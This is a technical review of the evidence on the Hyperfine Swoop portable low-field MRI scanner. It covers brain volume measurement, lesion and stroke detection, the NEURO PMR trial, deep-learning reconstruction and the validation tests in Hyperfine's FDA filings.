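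Among the 23 people with vascular risk factors in the study by Sorby-Adams and colleagues, WMH-SynthSeg's lesion volumes from the two scanners correlated at 0.92. Its volumes correlated less well with those from hand-drawn lesions, at 0.84 on high-field scans and 0.81 on Swoop scans. The program's measurements therefore agreed better across an up to 47-fold difference in field strength than they did with human measurements of the same image. With 23 people the confidence intervals overlap, so this result is only suggestive.

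The same group repeated the hippocampus comparison using FreeSurfer's labels as the reference. Correlations were above 0.83 for T1-weighted scans and 0.81 for T2-weighted scans. Typical volume differences were below 6.5% for T1-weighted scans and 8.3% for T2-weighted scans, compared with below 5% when SynthSeg provided the reference. FreeSurfer also makes errors, but they differ from SynthSeg's, so these larger differences are probably a fairer estimate of disagreement.

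The King's College London group asks for paired scans with hand-drawn labels, but none of the six main volume comparisons in this section's adult and infant data provides them for brain structures. Most participants were healthy volunteers who could lie still. The exceptions were the memory-clinic patients, who were well enough to attend an outpatient appointment.

### Whether the errors are small enough

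Comparing groups is the easiest use of brain volumes from portable scanners, because random errors average out and researchers can recruit more people. In Islam and colleagues' volunteers, hippocampal volume at 3 tesla varied between people by about 9% of the mean. Adding the Swoop's 3.04% variation between repeat scans would raise the number of participants needed by about 11%. If Swoop volumes correlate with high-field ones at r = 0.83, as Hsu and colleagues found, the increase is about 45%, because the correlation also reflects errors that recur every time the same person is scanned. A portable scanner could make up for either increase by reaching more people.

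The differences such studies look for can be large. According to earlier work cited by Sorby-Adams and colleagues, the hippocampus is 15 to 25% smaller in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease than in people with normal cognition. Their own Swoop volumes also showed smaller hippocampi in memory-clinic patients than in a comparison group with vascular risk factors. But the patients came from a Boston clinic in 2023 and 2024, and the comparison group came from a Connecticut hospital in 2021 and 2022. Differences in age, site or scanner software could have added to the gap.

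Low-field scans may also make age-related changes in brain volume look smaller than they are. Hsu and colleagues measured a significantly slower decline in grey matter with age on the Swoop than at high field. In *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, the effects of age had the same direction on both scanners but were weaker at 64 millitesla.

Judging one patient against norms is harder because most norms come from high-field scans, and the Swoop's typical bias, a small hippocampus and large ventricles, resembles the pattern of Alzheimer's disease. If age and head size are ignored, and the 3-tesla figures from Islam and colleagues are used as norms, the 6% underestimate that Hsu and colleagues found would place a volunteer with an average hippocampus at about the 26th percentile. The 15.8% underestimate from raw T1-weighted scans would place the same volunteer between the 4th and 5th percentile,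 where they might look ill. SynthSR's 7% overestimate would place them at about the 77th percentile, which could hide real shrinkage.

Norms built from Swoop scans, or a correction for the average bias, would remove most of this shift but not the scatter between individuals. With a correlation of 0.83 and a spread of 9%, a corrected Swoop volume would predict the high-field volume to within about 10% in 95% of people. That is precise enough to recognise a hippocampus 30% below average, but not to tell which side of the cutoff the person in the opening example is on, because their hippocampus is only 9% above it.

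If the bias stays constant, it doesn't affect comparisons of one patient's scans over time, and repeatability then limits the smallest change that can be detected. Both scans contain error, so a change must exceed about 2.77 times the rescan variation to fall outside the range that contains 95% of differences caused by noise alone. The table applies this threshold to the hippocampal figures from Hsu and colleagues and to a loss of 3 to 5% a year.

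| Scan | Rescan variation | Smallest change beyond noise | Time to lose that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 T | 0.74% | 2.1% | 5 to 8 months |
| Swoop, three T2 scans combined | 3.04% | 8.4% | 1.7 to 2.8 years |
| Swoop, three T1 scans combined | 4.44% | 12.3% | 2.5 to 4.1 years |

Even after that time, only about half of the patients who had lost that much would cross the threshold, because noise pushes some readings below it. These results also come from 20 healthy volunteers, and people with dementia find it harder to lie still. Scanning twice at each visit and averaging the measurements would cut the T2 threshold to about 6% but add 17 minutes in the scanner.

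On this evidence, the ventricles are a better target for follow-up, since their rescan variation on the Swoop was close to that at 3 tesla. The calculation also assumes that the scanner stays the same, but Hsu and colleagues caution that Hyperfine keeps changing its reconstruction software, which may change their measurements. A clinic that follows patients for years would need to rescan a few volunteers after each update to see whether the measured volumes had shifted.

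## Detecting lesions and making diagnoses from low-field scans

Every adult has a hippocampus in roughly the same place, so a program that measures it always has something to find. A patient may have no lesion, and a lesion can have almost any size, shape or position. Good volume measurements on Swoop scans therefore don't show that a doctor or a program can make a diagnosis from those scans.

Claims about diagnosis at low field often mix up three separate statements:

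- A trained reader can see the abnormality on a low-field scan.
- Software can find it on a low-field scan.
- Software built for high-field scans can find it on a low-field scan.

Human readers can succeed where software fails, because a radiologist recognises a bright vein and ignores it, while a program may count it as a lesion. Software that fails on low-field scans can work after developers adapt it to them. Most of the published evidence is about human readers.

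### What readers see in multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis (MS) damages patches of white matter, and neurologists use the number, size and spread of these lesions to diagnose it and choose treatment. Arnold and colleagues (2022) scanned 36 adults with known or suspected MS on a Swoop and a 3-tesla scanner on the same day. Their study, which Hyperfine supported through a research agreement, is one of 17 in Lockwood and Barrett's 2026 review, *Diagnostic performance of ultra-low-field neurological magnetic resonance imaging*. The raters looked at the low-field scans first so that the sharper ones could not influence them. The group excluded one patient for motion and two whose lesions did not meet the diagnostic criteria. At least one rater found a lesion on the Swoop scan in 31 of the other 33 patients (94%).

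The 94% is the share of patients in whom a rater saw at least one lesion, although *Low-field and portable MRI technology*, a 2025 review, reports it as the share of lesions detected. The difference is large, because a patient with thirty lesions counts as a success if a rater sees only one. These patients had lived with the disease for almost 14 years on average, so most had some large lesions. The largest lesion in each patient measured about 15 millimetres on both scanners. The smallest lesion that a rater could find averaged 5.7 millimetres on the Swoop and 2.1 millimetres at 3 tesla. If both were spheres, the first would have about 20 times the volume of the second.

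Missing small lesions matters more when making a first diagnosis of MS than when following someone who already has it. In 20 patients with optic neuritis or MS, Lim and colleagues (2024) measured a sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases found) of 56%, according to Lockwood and Barrett, and readers could not detect small lesions. Optic neuritis, an inflammation of the optic nerve, is often the first sign of MS, and the diagnosis then depends partly on finding lesions in several typical places. *Ultra-low-field MRI*, another 2025 review, reports that portable scans have high specificity (the share of normal cases correctly cleared) for this spread of lesions. Lesions seen on such a patient's Swoop scan are therefore probably real, but a clear scan does not rule out MS.

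Arnold and colleagues also tested whether averaging repeated scans could reveal a lesion that single scans missed. One woman had a 3 × 4 × 5 millimetre lesion that was clearly visible at 3 tesla but invisible on any single Swoop FLAIR scan. They averaged eight scans, moving her head slightly between them. The lesion became visible with three scans, and with all eight it had 72% of its 3-tesla contrast. This contrast came entirely from measurements of the patient, without using a prior, but the scans took 48 minutes and the researchers already knew where the lesion was.

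### Stroke and bleeding

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning that a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain and leaves an area of dead tissue called an infarct. Others are bleeds, and doctors have to tell the two apart quickly because clot-dissolving drugs would make a bleed worse. Studies at 64 millitesla by Sheth, Mazurek, Yuen, von Danwitz and their colleagues compared readers' findings with conventional MRI or CT (X-ray computed tomography). The table gives their results as Lockwood and Barrett report them. Midline shift is a sideways displacement of the brain by swelling or blood.

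| Study | Target | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheth and colleagues, 2022 | Midline shift | 102 | 93% | 96% |
| Mazurek and colleagues, 2021 | Bleeding | 144 | 80.4% | 96.6% |
| Mazurek and colleagues, 2023 | Bleeding | 189 | 92.1% | 99.3% |
| Yuen and colleagues, 2022 | Ischaemic stroke | 50 | 90% | No patients without stroke |
| von Danwitz and colleagues, 2025 | Ischaemic stroke | 17 | 67% | – |

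The reported percentages imply that readers found about 45 of 56 bleeds in the 2021 study and about 35 of 38 in the 2023 study. The later scans used deep-learning reconstruction, which may explain the improvement, but with so few bleeds the difference could also be due to chance. At the later rate, readers would miss about 8 bleeds in every 100.

Detection of ischaemic stroke again seems to depend on lesion size. Yuen and colleagues found infarcts as small as 4 millimetres, while von Danwitz and colleagues found none below 6 millimetres. A 4-millimetre sphere has about the same volume as one voxel in the Swoop's standard diffusion scan, so partial-volume averaging usually weakens its signal.

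Lockwood and Barrett pooled the 17 studies and got a sensitivity of 90% (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) and a specificity of 98% (97% to 99%). These figures combine several conditions, so they don't describe any single one. Readers recognised brain damage after cardiac arrest in all 19 patients but missed about 30 to 40% of lesions in infections and epilepsy. The results differed more between studies than chance would explain, and the reviewers recommend caution.

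The choice of patients probably makes the scanner look more accurate than it is, too. Six of the 17 studies included no normal patients, so they can be used to estimate sensitivity but not how often readers see a lesion that isn't there. Readers who expect every scan to show a stroke may also look harder than they would with a mix of normal and abnormal scans. Eight studies used CT as the comparison for some patients. CT misses many small strokes, so a small infarct that neither scan shows counts as agreement.

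Unreadable scans are another problem. Kuoy and colleagues (2022) classed ten of 36 examinations as non-diagnostic in a retrospective series at one centre. A hospital would have to repeat such scans or send the patient elsewhere, and a sensitivity based only on readable scans does not reflect these repeat scans and transfers.

There is also little evidence on stroke. *Low-Field and Portable MRI for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026), a systematic review, found 11 eligible studies among 1,717 records. They covered scanners from 64 millitesla to 0.55 tesla, and five used the Swoop. Studies in emergency departments avoid part of the selection problem because patients arrive there before their diagnosis is known. *PRIME* (2026), a randomised trial in one such department, was designed to give two thirds of patients both a portable and a conventional scan, and the rest only a conventional scan.

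### NEURO PMR and the meaning of 92%

NEURO PMR tested the Swoop at two ordinary neurology practices on 125 adults with headache, dementia, MS or tumours under surveillance. The trade news site AuntMinnie dates the article in the *Journal of Neuroimaging* to 21 August 2026. Each patient had a Swoop scan and a conventional scan, usually at 3 tesla, within 48 hours. Hyperfine (2025) stated that all enrolled patients had their Swoop scans on the next-generation machine with the Optive AI software, so the results come from a much newer system than those used in most of the MS and stroke studies.

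In its account of the article, Hyperfine (2026) reports that the two scans agreed in 92% of cases on whether a structural abnormality was present on blinded review, and in 98% when the reviewers had clinical information. According to the company's January announcement of the same percentages, independent neuroradiologists did the blinded review. The 98% came from a neurologist and a neuroimager who did "unblinded paired image reviews" with the patient's history. This description suggests that they had both scans in front of them.

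The blinded figure, 92%, is the relevant one for a clinic whose only scanner is a Swoop, because it estimates how often a specialist with only the portable scan would reach the same yes-or-no verdict as one with the high-field scan. The unblinded figure, 98%, estimates how often the two scans look compatible to someone who can compare them. A reader who has seen a lesion at 3 tesla knows where to look on the Swoop scan and may accept a faint smudge that nobody would have reported without the high-field scan. The rise from 92% to 98% doesn't show how much the history helped, because the readers, the blinding and the history all changed together.

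If all 125 patients were counted, 92% agreement means that the portable and high-field verdicts differed in ten of them. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be between about 86% and 96%. What the ten disagreements mean depends on how many patients were normal at high field. The table shows two extreme cases, one in which the portable scan missed an abnormality in all ten patients and one in which all ten were false alarms.

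| Abnormal at high field | Sensitivity if all ten were misses | Specificity if all ten were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 125 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 of 125 | 80% | 87% |
| 100 of 125 | 90% | 60% |

If four in five patients were normal, portable scans that missed 40% of abnormal patients would still agree with high-field scans 92% of the time. The two releases and the conference abstract on the first 50 patients, Mechtler, Samuel and colleagues (2026), *Brain Imaging in the Neurology Clinic*, do not give the number of normal patients. White matter disease, tumours and old infarcts were the most common findings in those 50, so the share of abnormal scans may have been fairly high.

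Two readings can also agree that a patient has an abnormality but differ on what it is. Hyperfine's wording implies that the reviewers recorded only whether an abnormality was present. If so, a patient with white matter disease on both scans and a small tumour on the 3-tesla scan only would count as concordant. However, some of the disagreement may not be due to the scanner, because two radiologists can read the same 3-tesla images differently. A second blinded reading of the high-field scans would show how often this happens.

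The releases and the abstract contain no funding statement, but Hyperfine was closely involved. The American Academy of Neurology's *Disclosures for "Brain Imaging in the Neurology Clinic"* (2026) shows that at least three of the abstract's seven authors had financial ties to the company. One is an employee who owns stock, another received between $10,000 and $49,999 as a consultant, and a third between $500 and $4,999. The 92% would be more convincing if a group without such ties replicated it and reported the results by type and size of lesion.

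### Lesion software built for high-field scans

Arnold and colleagues also ran MIMoSA, a lesion program designed for 3-tesla images, on both sets of scans. MIMoSA combines several types of MRI scan to estimate the probability that each voxel belongs to a lesion. They used the same probability cutoff, 0.2, for both scanners and compared MIMoSA's Swoop result with its 3-tesla result. They counted a lesion as found if the two outlines shared at least one voxel. For scale, the table also gives the diameter of a sphere of each volume.

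| Lesions larger than | Diameter as a sphere | 3 T lesions also found at 64 mT | 64 mT detections with no match at 3 T | The same after manual clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mL | 12.4 mm | 93% | 36% | 11% |
| 1.5 mL | 14.2 mm | 100% | 22% | 9% |
| 2.5 mL | 16.8 mm | 100% | 3% | 0% |

MIMoSA could therefore find large lesions on scans it was not designed for, but it also marked many places with no lesion. More than three quarters of all its detections matched no lesion on the 3-tesla scans, whatever brightness cutoff the group chose. Bright veins, the pineal gland (a small structure near the centre of the brain) and artefacts at the brain's edge caused many of the false alarms. When the group deleted only the large veins and pineal cysts by hand, the false-alarm rate above 1 millilitre fell from 36% to 11%. Trained readers quickly dismiss such spots, which is how they could work with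 lesions of 5.7 millimetres, or about 0.1 millilitres.

Total lesion volumes seem to agree much better between the scanners than individual detections do. They had a correlation of 0.89 and similar averages, at 13.5 millilitres on the Swoop and 11.9 at 3 tesla. But the limits of agreement ran from −19.0 to +15.9 millilitres, a range wider than the average patient's total lesion volume, and the mean Dice overlap between the lesion outlines was only 0.23. The Swoop overestimated lesion volume in patients with few lesions and underestimated it in patients with many.

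### Lesion software adapted to low-field scans

WMH-SynthSeg should do better, because its developers trained it on simulated images, some at the Swoop's resolution. Bergsland, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-low-field MRI for bedside imaging of severe multiple sclerosis*, ran it on Swoop scans of 14 healthy adults and 33 people with MS, who all had a 3-tesla scan within 28 days. For comparison, they measured lesions with a separate deep-learning classifier and corrected its output by hand.

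WMH-SynthSeg automatically marked an average of 3.0 millilitres of lesions on healthy adults' T1-weighted Swoop scans, while the corrected measurements were 0.0 on both scanners. Based on this result, the group warns of false positives. The error was larger on the FLAIR scans, where the program marked 5.7 millilitres, against 0.2 after manual correction.

Bergsland and colleagues also scanned people with progressive MS, including care home residents, using only the Swoop. Average lesion volumes from both parts of the study show how the error changes with the amount of disease.

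| Group | Corrected by hand (mL) | WMH-SynthSeg on FLAIR (mL) | Difference (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults (14) | 0.2 | 5.7 | +5.5 |
| MS, first cohort (33) | 10.5 | 12.1 | +1.6 |
| Progressive MS, less severe (16) | 23.8 | 17.3 | −6.5 |
| Progressive MS, severe (22) | 27.5 | 18.8 | −8.7 |

MIMoSA made the same kind of error. Between healthy adults and people with severe MS, the corrected lesion volume rises by 27.3 millilitres, but the automatic estimate rises by only 13.1. If MIMoSA underestimates change within one person to the same degree, a patient whose lesions grow by 4 millilitres would appear to gain about 2.

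A doctor can't fix this by changing the cutoff. At 3 tesla, the corrected lesion volume in healthy adults averaged 0.4 millilitres with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a clinic might treat anything above 1.2 millilitres as abnormal. Almost every healthy adult would exceed that cutoff when WMH-SynthSeg measures lesion volume on Swoop scans. A cutoff of 9.5 millilitres would classify nearly all of them as normal, but if the volumes follow a bell curve, about a third of the people with MS would also fall below it.

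WMH-SynthSeg nevertheless separated the MS group from the healthy group best on the usual statistical measure. After allowing for age and sex, group membership explained 24% of the variation in its FLAIR volumes, against 16% for the corrected Swoop volumes and 14% for the corrected 3-tesla ones. This doesn't make it the most accurate method, because its volumes varied less from patient to patient (a standard deviation of 5.9 millilitres, compared with 12.7 after correction), and a smaller spread makes a group difference stand out more.

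The corrected volumes from the two scanners agreed well, with intraclass correlations of 0.92 for lesions bright on T2-weighted images and 0.87 for lesions dark on T1-weighted images. One experienced reader made all the corrections without knowing who was ill. A person checking a program's output could therefore get useful lesion volumes from a Swoop scan, but the published volumes don't show how well the separate classifier did before correction.

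A similar problem appeared with brain volumes in the care-home patients. SIENAX, an older program that sorts tissue mainly by brightness, measured the cortex as 15% smaller in severe than in less severe MS. WMH-SynthSeg measured it as only 6% smaller, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, sex and head size. Bergsland and colleagues suspect that WMH-SynthSeg biases its volume estimates towards those of an average brain. That would fit with how such networks place borders that aren't visible in the scan, but there were no 3-tesla scans of these patients to show which program was right. WMH-SynthSeg also failed to segment the thalamus in five of the 22 people with severe MS.

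Johnson and colleagues used WMH-SynthSeg to measure lesions in people with vascular risk factors. In the 36 who also had a conventional scan within a year, lesion volumes from the low-field and conventional scans correlated at 0.87. As expected, volumes rose with age (r = 0.52) and were larger in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke (an average of 12.2 millilitres, compared with 8.8 in the others). If the program added several false millilitres to everyone's volume, these correlations and the difference between groups would barely change. The results therefore support using it for research on groups, but don't show that it can tell whether a given person has lesions.

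### Models that make a diagnosis

A diagnostic classifier gives a single probability for the whole scan, such as the probability that it shows a stroke, a bleed, a tumour, hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the ventricles) or dementia. Nobody appears to have trained such a model on high-field scans, tested it on Swoop and high-field scans of the same patients, and published both scores. Foundation models, which learn from very large collections of scans and can then be used for many tasks, also seem to be untested on real 64-millitesla scans.

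The fall in diagnostic performance from 3 tesla to 64 millitesla is therefore unknown, and there is far less direct evidence on diagnostic models than on volumetry. The reader studies can't fill this gap, because Lockwood and Barrett set out to exclude any study that used AI to read or improve the images. Their pooled 90% describes human readers and isn't evidence for a classifier's performance.

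Readers in these studies can see large bleeds, midline shift and lesions over about 6 millimetres on Swoop scans. A network that misses these is probably misreading scans that do show them, and training on low-field examples could fix that. Readers often find nothing on a single scan when a lesion is below about 5 millimetres, so a miss at that size is more likely to mean that the scan didn't record the lesion.

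False alarms could be the harder problem. MIMoSA wrongly marked bright veins and artefacts at the edge of the brain as lesions, and a classifier trained on high-field images could make the same mistake. A radiologist can delete a vein that a segmentation program has outlined, but if the same vein leads a classifier to report a 70% probability of stroke, the radiologist sees only the number. Raising the cutoff for low-field scans would reduce such alarms, but developers would need Swoop scans of both sick and healthy people to choose the new cutoff, and a separate set to test it.

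Low-field scans paired with reliable reference scans are scarce. The 2023 study of bleeding was the largest in Lockwood and Barrett's review, but it included only about 38 bleeds, enough to estimate the readers' sensitivity as somewhere between 79% and 97%. To estimate a classifier's sensitivity to within five percentage points, if it is near 90%, researchers would need about 140 patients with a bleed, each with a Swoop scan and a reliable reference scan taken close together.

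## Reconstruction and denoising built into the scanner

A current Swoop processes its images with its own neural networks before segmentation and lesion programs receive them. Unlike a later enhancement model, the scanner's software can check its image against the raw k-space data. How well this check protects a patient depends on how much of k-space the scanner measured and how noisy the measurements were.

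### Fitting an image to the measurements

Most modern reconstruction methods look for the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

Here y is the k-space measurements, and A is a model of the scanner that predicts the measurements an image would produce. In a simple scan, A multiplies the image by the coil's sensitivity at each point, applies the Fourier transform and keeps only the stripes that the scanner sampled. The first term is the misfit, the sum of squared differences between prediction and measurement. R(x) is the prior, a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a plausible scan, and λ sets how much the prior counts.

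Linear reconstruction has no regularisation term R, so all the noise in the data ends up in the image. Compressed sensing, an older method, uses a hand-designed prior. It splits the image into patterns of different sizes and penalises their total strength. A real image needs only a few strong patterns, while noise spreads thinly over all of them, so the penalty mostly removes noise. Deep-learning methods learn the prior from example scans instead.

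A weak magnet makes the prior more important. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and R measures how improbable an image is (the negative logarithm of its probability), then setting λ = 2σ² gives the most probable image given the measurements. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the weight of the prior. The Swoop's SNR is at best 3.7 times lower than that of a 3-tesla scan, so the prior should get more than 13 times as much weight as it would at 3 tesla.

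### Why a good fit can still be wrong

Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring voxels, and the sum is 10. The pairs (5, 5), (9, 1) and (2, 8) all fit the measurement exactly. With a prior that favours smooth images, the reconstruction is (5, 5). If the patient's true values are 9 and 1, the image is wrong even though the misfit is zero. In general, if z is any pattern that the scanner doesn't record, then Az = 0, so the images x and x + z fit equally well and only the prior determines which one is reconstructed.

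Because the scanner's recorded measurements are noisy, an image can fit them acceptably and still be wrong. Suppose a slice has 10,000 measurements and contains a lesion one voxel wide that stands out from its surroundings by five times the noise, enough for most readers to see. The misfit is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded measurements, in units of the noise variance. For the correct image it is about 10,000 and typically varies by 141 from scan to scan. Deleting the lesion raises it by about 25, too little to notice in the total. The lesion would show up in a map of the differences, but making that map requires the raw data.

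### How an unrolled network works

An unrolled network alternates between fitting the data and applying a learned prior, for a fixed number of rounds. Shimron and colleagues built one with ten blocks for their 6.5-millitesla scanner. It works as follows:

1. The software makes a rough first image from the sampled part of k-space.
2. It calculates the measurements this image would have produced, compares them with the real ones and adjusts the image to reduce the difference.
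3. Learned layers convert the image into a form in which noise should appear as small values. The software sets values below a threshold to zero, shrinks the others by the same amount and converts the result back into an image.
4. In the data consistency step, the software calculates the image's k-space and overwrites the sampled positions with the original measurements.
5. The next block repeats steps 2 to 4 with its own learned weights.

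With a threshold of 1, a value of 3 becomes 2 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0, whether it came from noise or from a faint lesion.

Shimron and colleagues left data consistency out of the last block of their network, because overwriting the sampled positions with the measured values also puts the noise back. Their final image therefore doesn't have to match the measurements exactly. Any method that removes noise at these field strengths has to allow a similar mismatch.

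They compared their unrolled network with compressed sensing, a transformer (a larger and more flexible kind of network) with data consistency, and AUTOMAP, which learns to go straight from k-space to an image without a built-in model of the scanner. The tests used high-field scans with added noise and real scans at 6.5 millitesla and 3 tesla. The unrolled network and the transformer did better than compressed sensing and AUTOMAP. The transformer was best when the signal was strong, and the unrolled network did better when it was very weak. The unrolled network has about 99,000 adjustable parameters, and the transformer has 8.3 million. Compressed sensing did worse than both even though they tuned it against the reference image each time, which is impossible in real use.

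The networks learned mostly from 1.5- and 3-tesla brain scans, which the group first reduced to the coarse resolution of its own scanner, so they could learn to fill in skipped stripes and remove noise, but not to add detail finer than the scanner was set to record. This is much safer than turning thick slices into one-millimetre voxels. However, the prior still comes from high-field scans, which have different tissue contrast from low-field scans.

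The group also showed that the choice of reference image can change which method scores best. Low-field references contain noise, so a method that correctly removes noise matches them less closely and can score lower than one that keeps some of it.

### What Hyperfine has built into the Swoop

The FDA cleared the Swoop's first deep-learning reconstruction in November 2021, for T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images. *Hyperfine Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a company white paper by Sofka, Siddiqui and Siegel, describes it. Sofka and Siddiqui worked for Hyperfine, and Siegel was a radiology professor at the University of Maryland.

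The software has two learned stages. Advanced Gridding turns k-space into an image using six blocks that resemble those of an unrolled network, each with a comparison to the original data. Advanced Denoising then removes noise from that image, one small patch at a time. According to the white paper, the k-space comparison ensures that the software does not modify the measurements. This can be true only of the gridding stage, because an image that reproduced the noisy measurements exactly would contain the noise that the denoiser removes. In the terms used here, the Swoop performs a reconstruction and then a mild enhancement, without checking the enhanced image against k-space.

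Sofka and colleagues report a 60% gain in SNR over linear reconstruction. Averaging about 2.6 scans would raise SNR by the same amount without changing a lesion's true contrast, whereas a denoiser can smooth a faint lesion along with the noise.

Working in small patches limits what the software can invent. According to FDA's file on the August 2026 clearance, the training patches came from natural images as well as MRI. A network trained this way learns about edges and textures, not where a hippocampus belongs, so it is unlikely to add a structure that isn't in the scan. It could more plausibly make a small lesion fade away or turn a clump of noise into a definite spot. Hyperfine states in the same file that the models are "explicitly prevented from changing image features including pathology", but doesn't explain how.

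In July 2024, according to FDA, the Swoop still reconstructed diffusion images with FISTA, an iterative algorithm widely used for compressed sensing, and used deep learning only to denoise the result. Hyperfine links Optive AI to the clearance of May 2025 for scanners already in use. According to FDA's comparison with the previous version, the new version extended Advanced Gridding to diffusion scans, in combination with FISTA, and added a step called Advanced Interpolation after the denoising. Interpolation normally estimates values between measured voxels, so an image can have finer pixels than the scan's true resolution. Hyperfine doesn't say in the file whether its version uses a neural network.

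Since then, learned reconstruction has covered every standard sequence on the Swoop. The December 2025 release added diffusion imaging in several directions. Water moves more easily along white-matter fibres than across them, so an image made with a single direction can make healthy fibres look bright, like a fresh stroke. Combining directions removes most of this effect. According to the FDA, the release did not change the reconstruction networks.

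### The tests in the FDA filings

Hyperfine wrote the summaries that FDA publishes, and those since 2025 describe the same three tests. The table gives the number of patients and images in each.

| Clearance | Change | Simulated data | Lesion contrast | Radiologists' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Optive AI on the older scanner | 44 / 92, plus 34 / 65 for diffusion | 43 / 95 | 46 / 177, five readers |
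| 30 May 2025 | Next-generation scanner | 40 / 111, plus 29 / 94 for diffusion | 15 / 46 | 32 / 167, five readers |
| 12 December 2025 | Multi-direction diffusion | 8 / 31 | 12 / 45 | 34 / 102, four readers |
| 19 August 2026 | Isotropic sequences | 50 / 206 | 13 / 51 | 41 / 152, five readers |

Hyperfine simulated k-space data from a set of target images and reconstructed it with both the learned and the linear method. The learned method came closer to the targets every time, but the summaries include no scores. The targets included Swoop images, and those in the August 2026 test had been processed with the modified software. If that software used the learned reconstruction, the test partly measured whether the network could reproduce images like its own output. Simulated data may also lack the interference and field errors of a real scan.

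**Lesion contrast.** For each marked lesion, Hyperfine divided the difference in brightness between the lesion and healthy white matter by the noise. This contrast-to-noise ratio was at least as high with learned as with linear reconstruction. But the ratio can rise even when a lesion loses contrast, so the result does not establish Hyperfine's conclusion that its software does not reduce lesion contrast. For example, if a lesion is 10 units brighter than white matter and the noise is 5, the ratio is 2. A denoiser that cuts the difference to 7 and the noise to 2.5 raises the ratio to 2.8, although the lesion has lost 30% of its contrast.

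Every image in the contrast test had to show a visible lesion, so the test could not measure how often the software erases faint lesions or creates false ones in healthy brains.

Radiologists saw the linear and learned versions side by side and rated image quality and consistency of diagnosis on a five-point scale with a maximum of 2. Passing required a median of at least 0 in every category and at least 1 in one of the quality categories. The median was 2 in all four filings. For the May 2025 filing on the older scanner, that figure comes from a summary by Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA's device files. This is good evidence that radiologists prefer the learned images and rarely see a conflict between the two versions. But both versions come from the same scan, so a lesion missing from both counts as agreement. None of these tests compared a reader's diagnosis with a high-field scan.

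The patients tested also differ from those the scanner is cleared for. In the test of T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images for the older scanner, 16% of patients were under two. None of the later filings lists anyone of that age, although many patients' ages are missing. FDA still cleared the next-generation scanner for use from birth. Infants have unusual tissue contrast, which a learned prior is most likely to handle badly.

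### Automatic measurements

Hyperfine also sells BrainInsight, analysis software for the Swoop. It outlines the whole brain and the lateral ventricles, calculates their volumes and measures midline shift. Images go to a cloud server, and results come back in about seven minutes for a physician to review.

The December 2022 filing, as republished by Innolitics, extended the ventricle and midline measurements to children aged two and over. The average error for midline shift was 0.75 to 1.01 millimetres, depending on the sequence. Surgeons often use a shift of more than 5 millimetres as one reason to operate on a bleed, so an average error of about 1 millimetre is useful, although it doesn't show how large the worst errors were.

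Results for ventricle volumes were weaker. The table compares the software with human annotators in the two 2022 filings. The reference in both was a consensus of the annotators' own outlines on the Swoop scan, which somewhat favours the annotators.

| Filing and scan | Dice, software (left / right) | Volume error, software | Volume error, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, T1 | 84% / 82% | 8% / 7% | 8% / 11% |
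| July, T2 | 81% / 79% | 11% / 19% | 27% / 26% |
| December, T1 | 85% / 83% | 25% / 26% | 9% / 11% |
| December, T2 | 84% / 82% | 27% / 26% | 21% / 20% |
| December, fast T2 | 86% / 86% | 26% / 23% | 17% / 13% |
| December, FLAIR | 89% / 88% | 9% / 11% | 7% / 8% |

On T1-weighted scans, the software's volume error roughly tripled between July and December, while the overlap barely changed. The December version still passed because Hyperfine required only that the software's "discrepancy" be no worse than the average annotator's. The summary doesn't define "discrepancy" for ventricles, but it seems, from the values, to measure overlap, which can be high even when the volume is wrong.

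The December test set included children, whose ventricles are small, so the same absolute error is a larger percentage. That can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators' error on T1-weighted scans hardly changed. The models, the scanner software and the patients could all have contributed. A doctor following a child with hydrocephalus would want to know which of these did, since an error of 25% could hide growth of the ventricles.

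### A software update is an acquisition shift

BrainInsight also provides the clearest evidence that a new reconstruction can make old analysis software unsuitable. Its first version measured conventionally reconstructed images. After the Swoop switched to learned reconstruction, Hyperfine changed BrainInsight's machine-learning models to process the new images, according to the July 2022 filing republished by Innolitics. The company also retested the software, although the magnet was the same.

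An outside developer faces the same problem with less information. Linear reconstruction leaves a fairly even grain across the image. A denoiser flattens smooth areas, makes some edges look sharper and may leave blotches where the noise was strong. On denoised images, a segmentation network that learned to find a border through grain may place it slightly differently, and a lesion program with a fixed cutoff may mark more or fewer spots. Upgrades can also change the scan sequences. Hyperfine (2022) added two in a single upgrade, including the fast T2 scan, and the company warns in its specification sheet that future updates may alter the sequences listed there.

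Small shifts can matter for a patient who has repeated scans. If an update made every hippocampus measure 3% smaller, the change would look like seven to twelve months of shrinkage at the rates typical before Alzheimer's disease. Repeatability studies don't detect such errors unless an update falls between the scans.

For the August 2026 clearance, Hyperfine retested its unchanged reconstruction models on images from the new sequences to see whether their performance had drifted. Nobody has an equivalent duty to retest SynthSeg or WMH-SynthSeg on Swoop images after each release.

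The published studies can't show how large the effect is, because the volume studies described earlier differed in volunteers, sequences and analysis methods as well as software versions. To isolate the software's effect, researchers could reconstruct the same raw data with the old and new versions and run the same segmentation program on both images. Hyperfine already reconstructs the same scans in two ways for its radiologists, so it could probably do this with little extra work.

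FDA filings record only some updates. FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make agreed changes to an AI model without a new application. FDA's record for the Swoop's August 2026 clearance shows no such plan, so major changes should still appear as new filings. Smaller changes may not need a filing, and none of the filings measures how updates affect other companies' software.

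### What outsiders can check

Hyperfine bases its case on the k-space comparison, the small patches and the radiologists' ratings, which are sensible safeguards. The NEURO PMR trial offers some support from patients, since 92% of blinded verdicts on Optive AI scans matched those from conventional MRI. But that result reflects the whole system, including the magnet and the reader, so it can't show whether the reconstruction removed or created anything.

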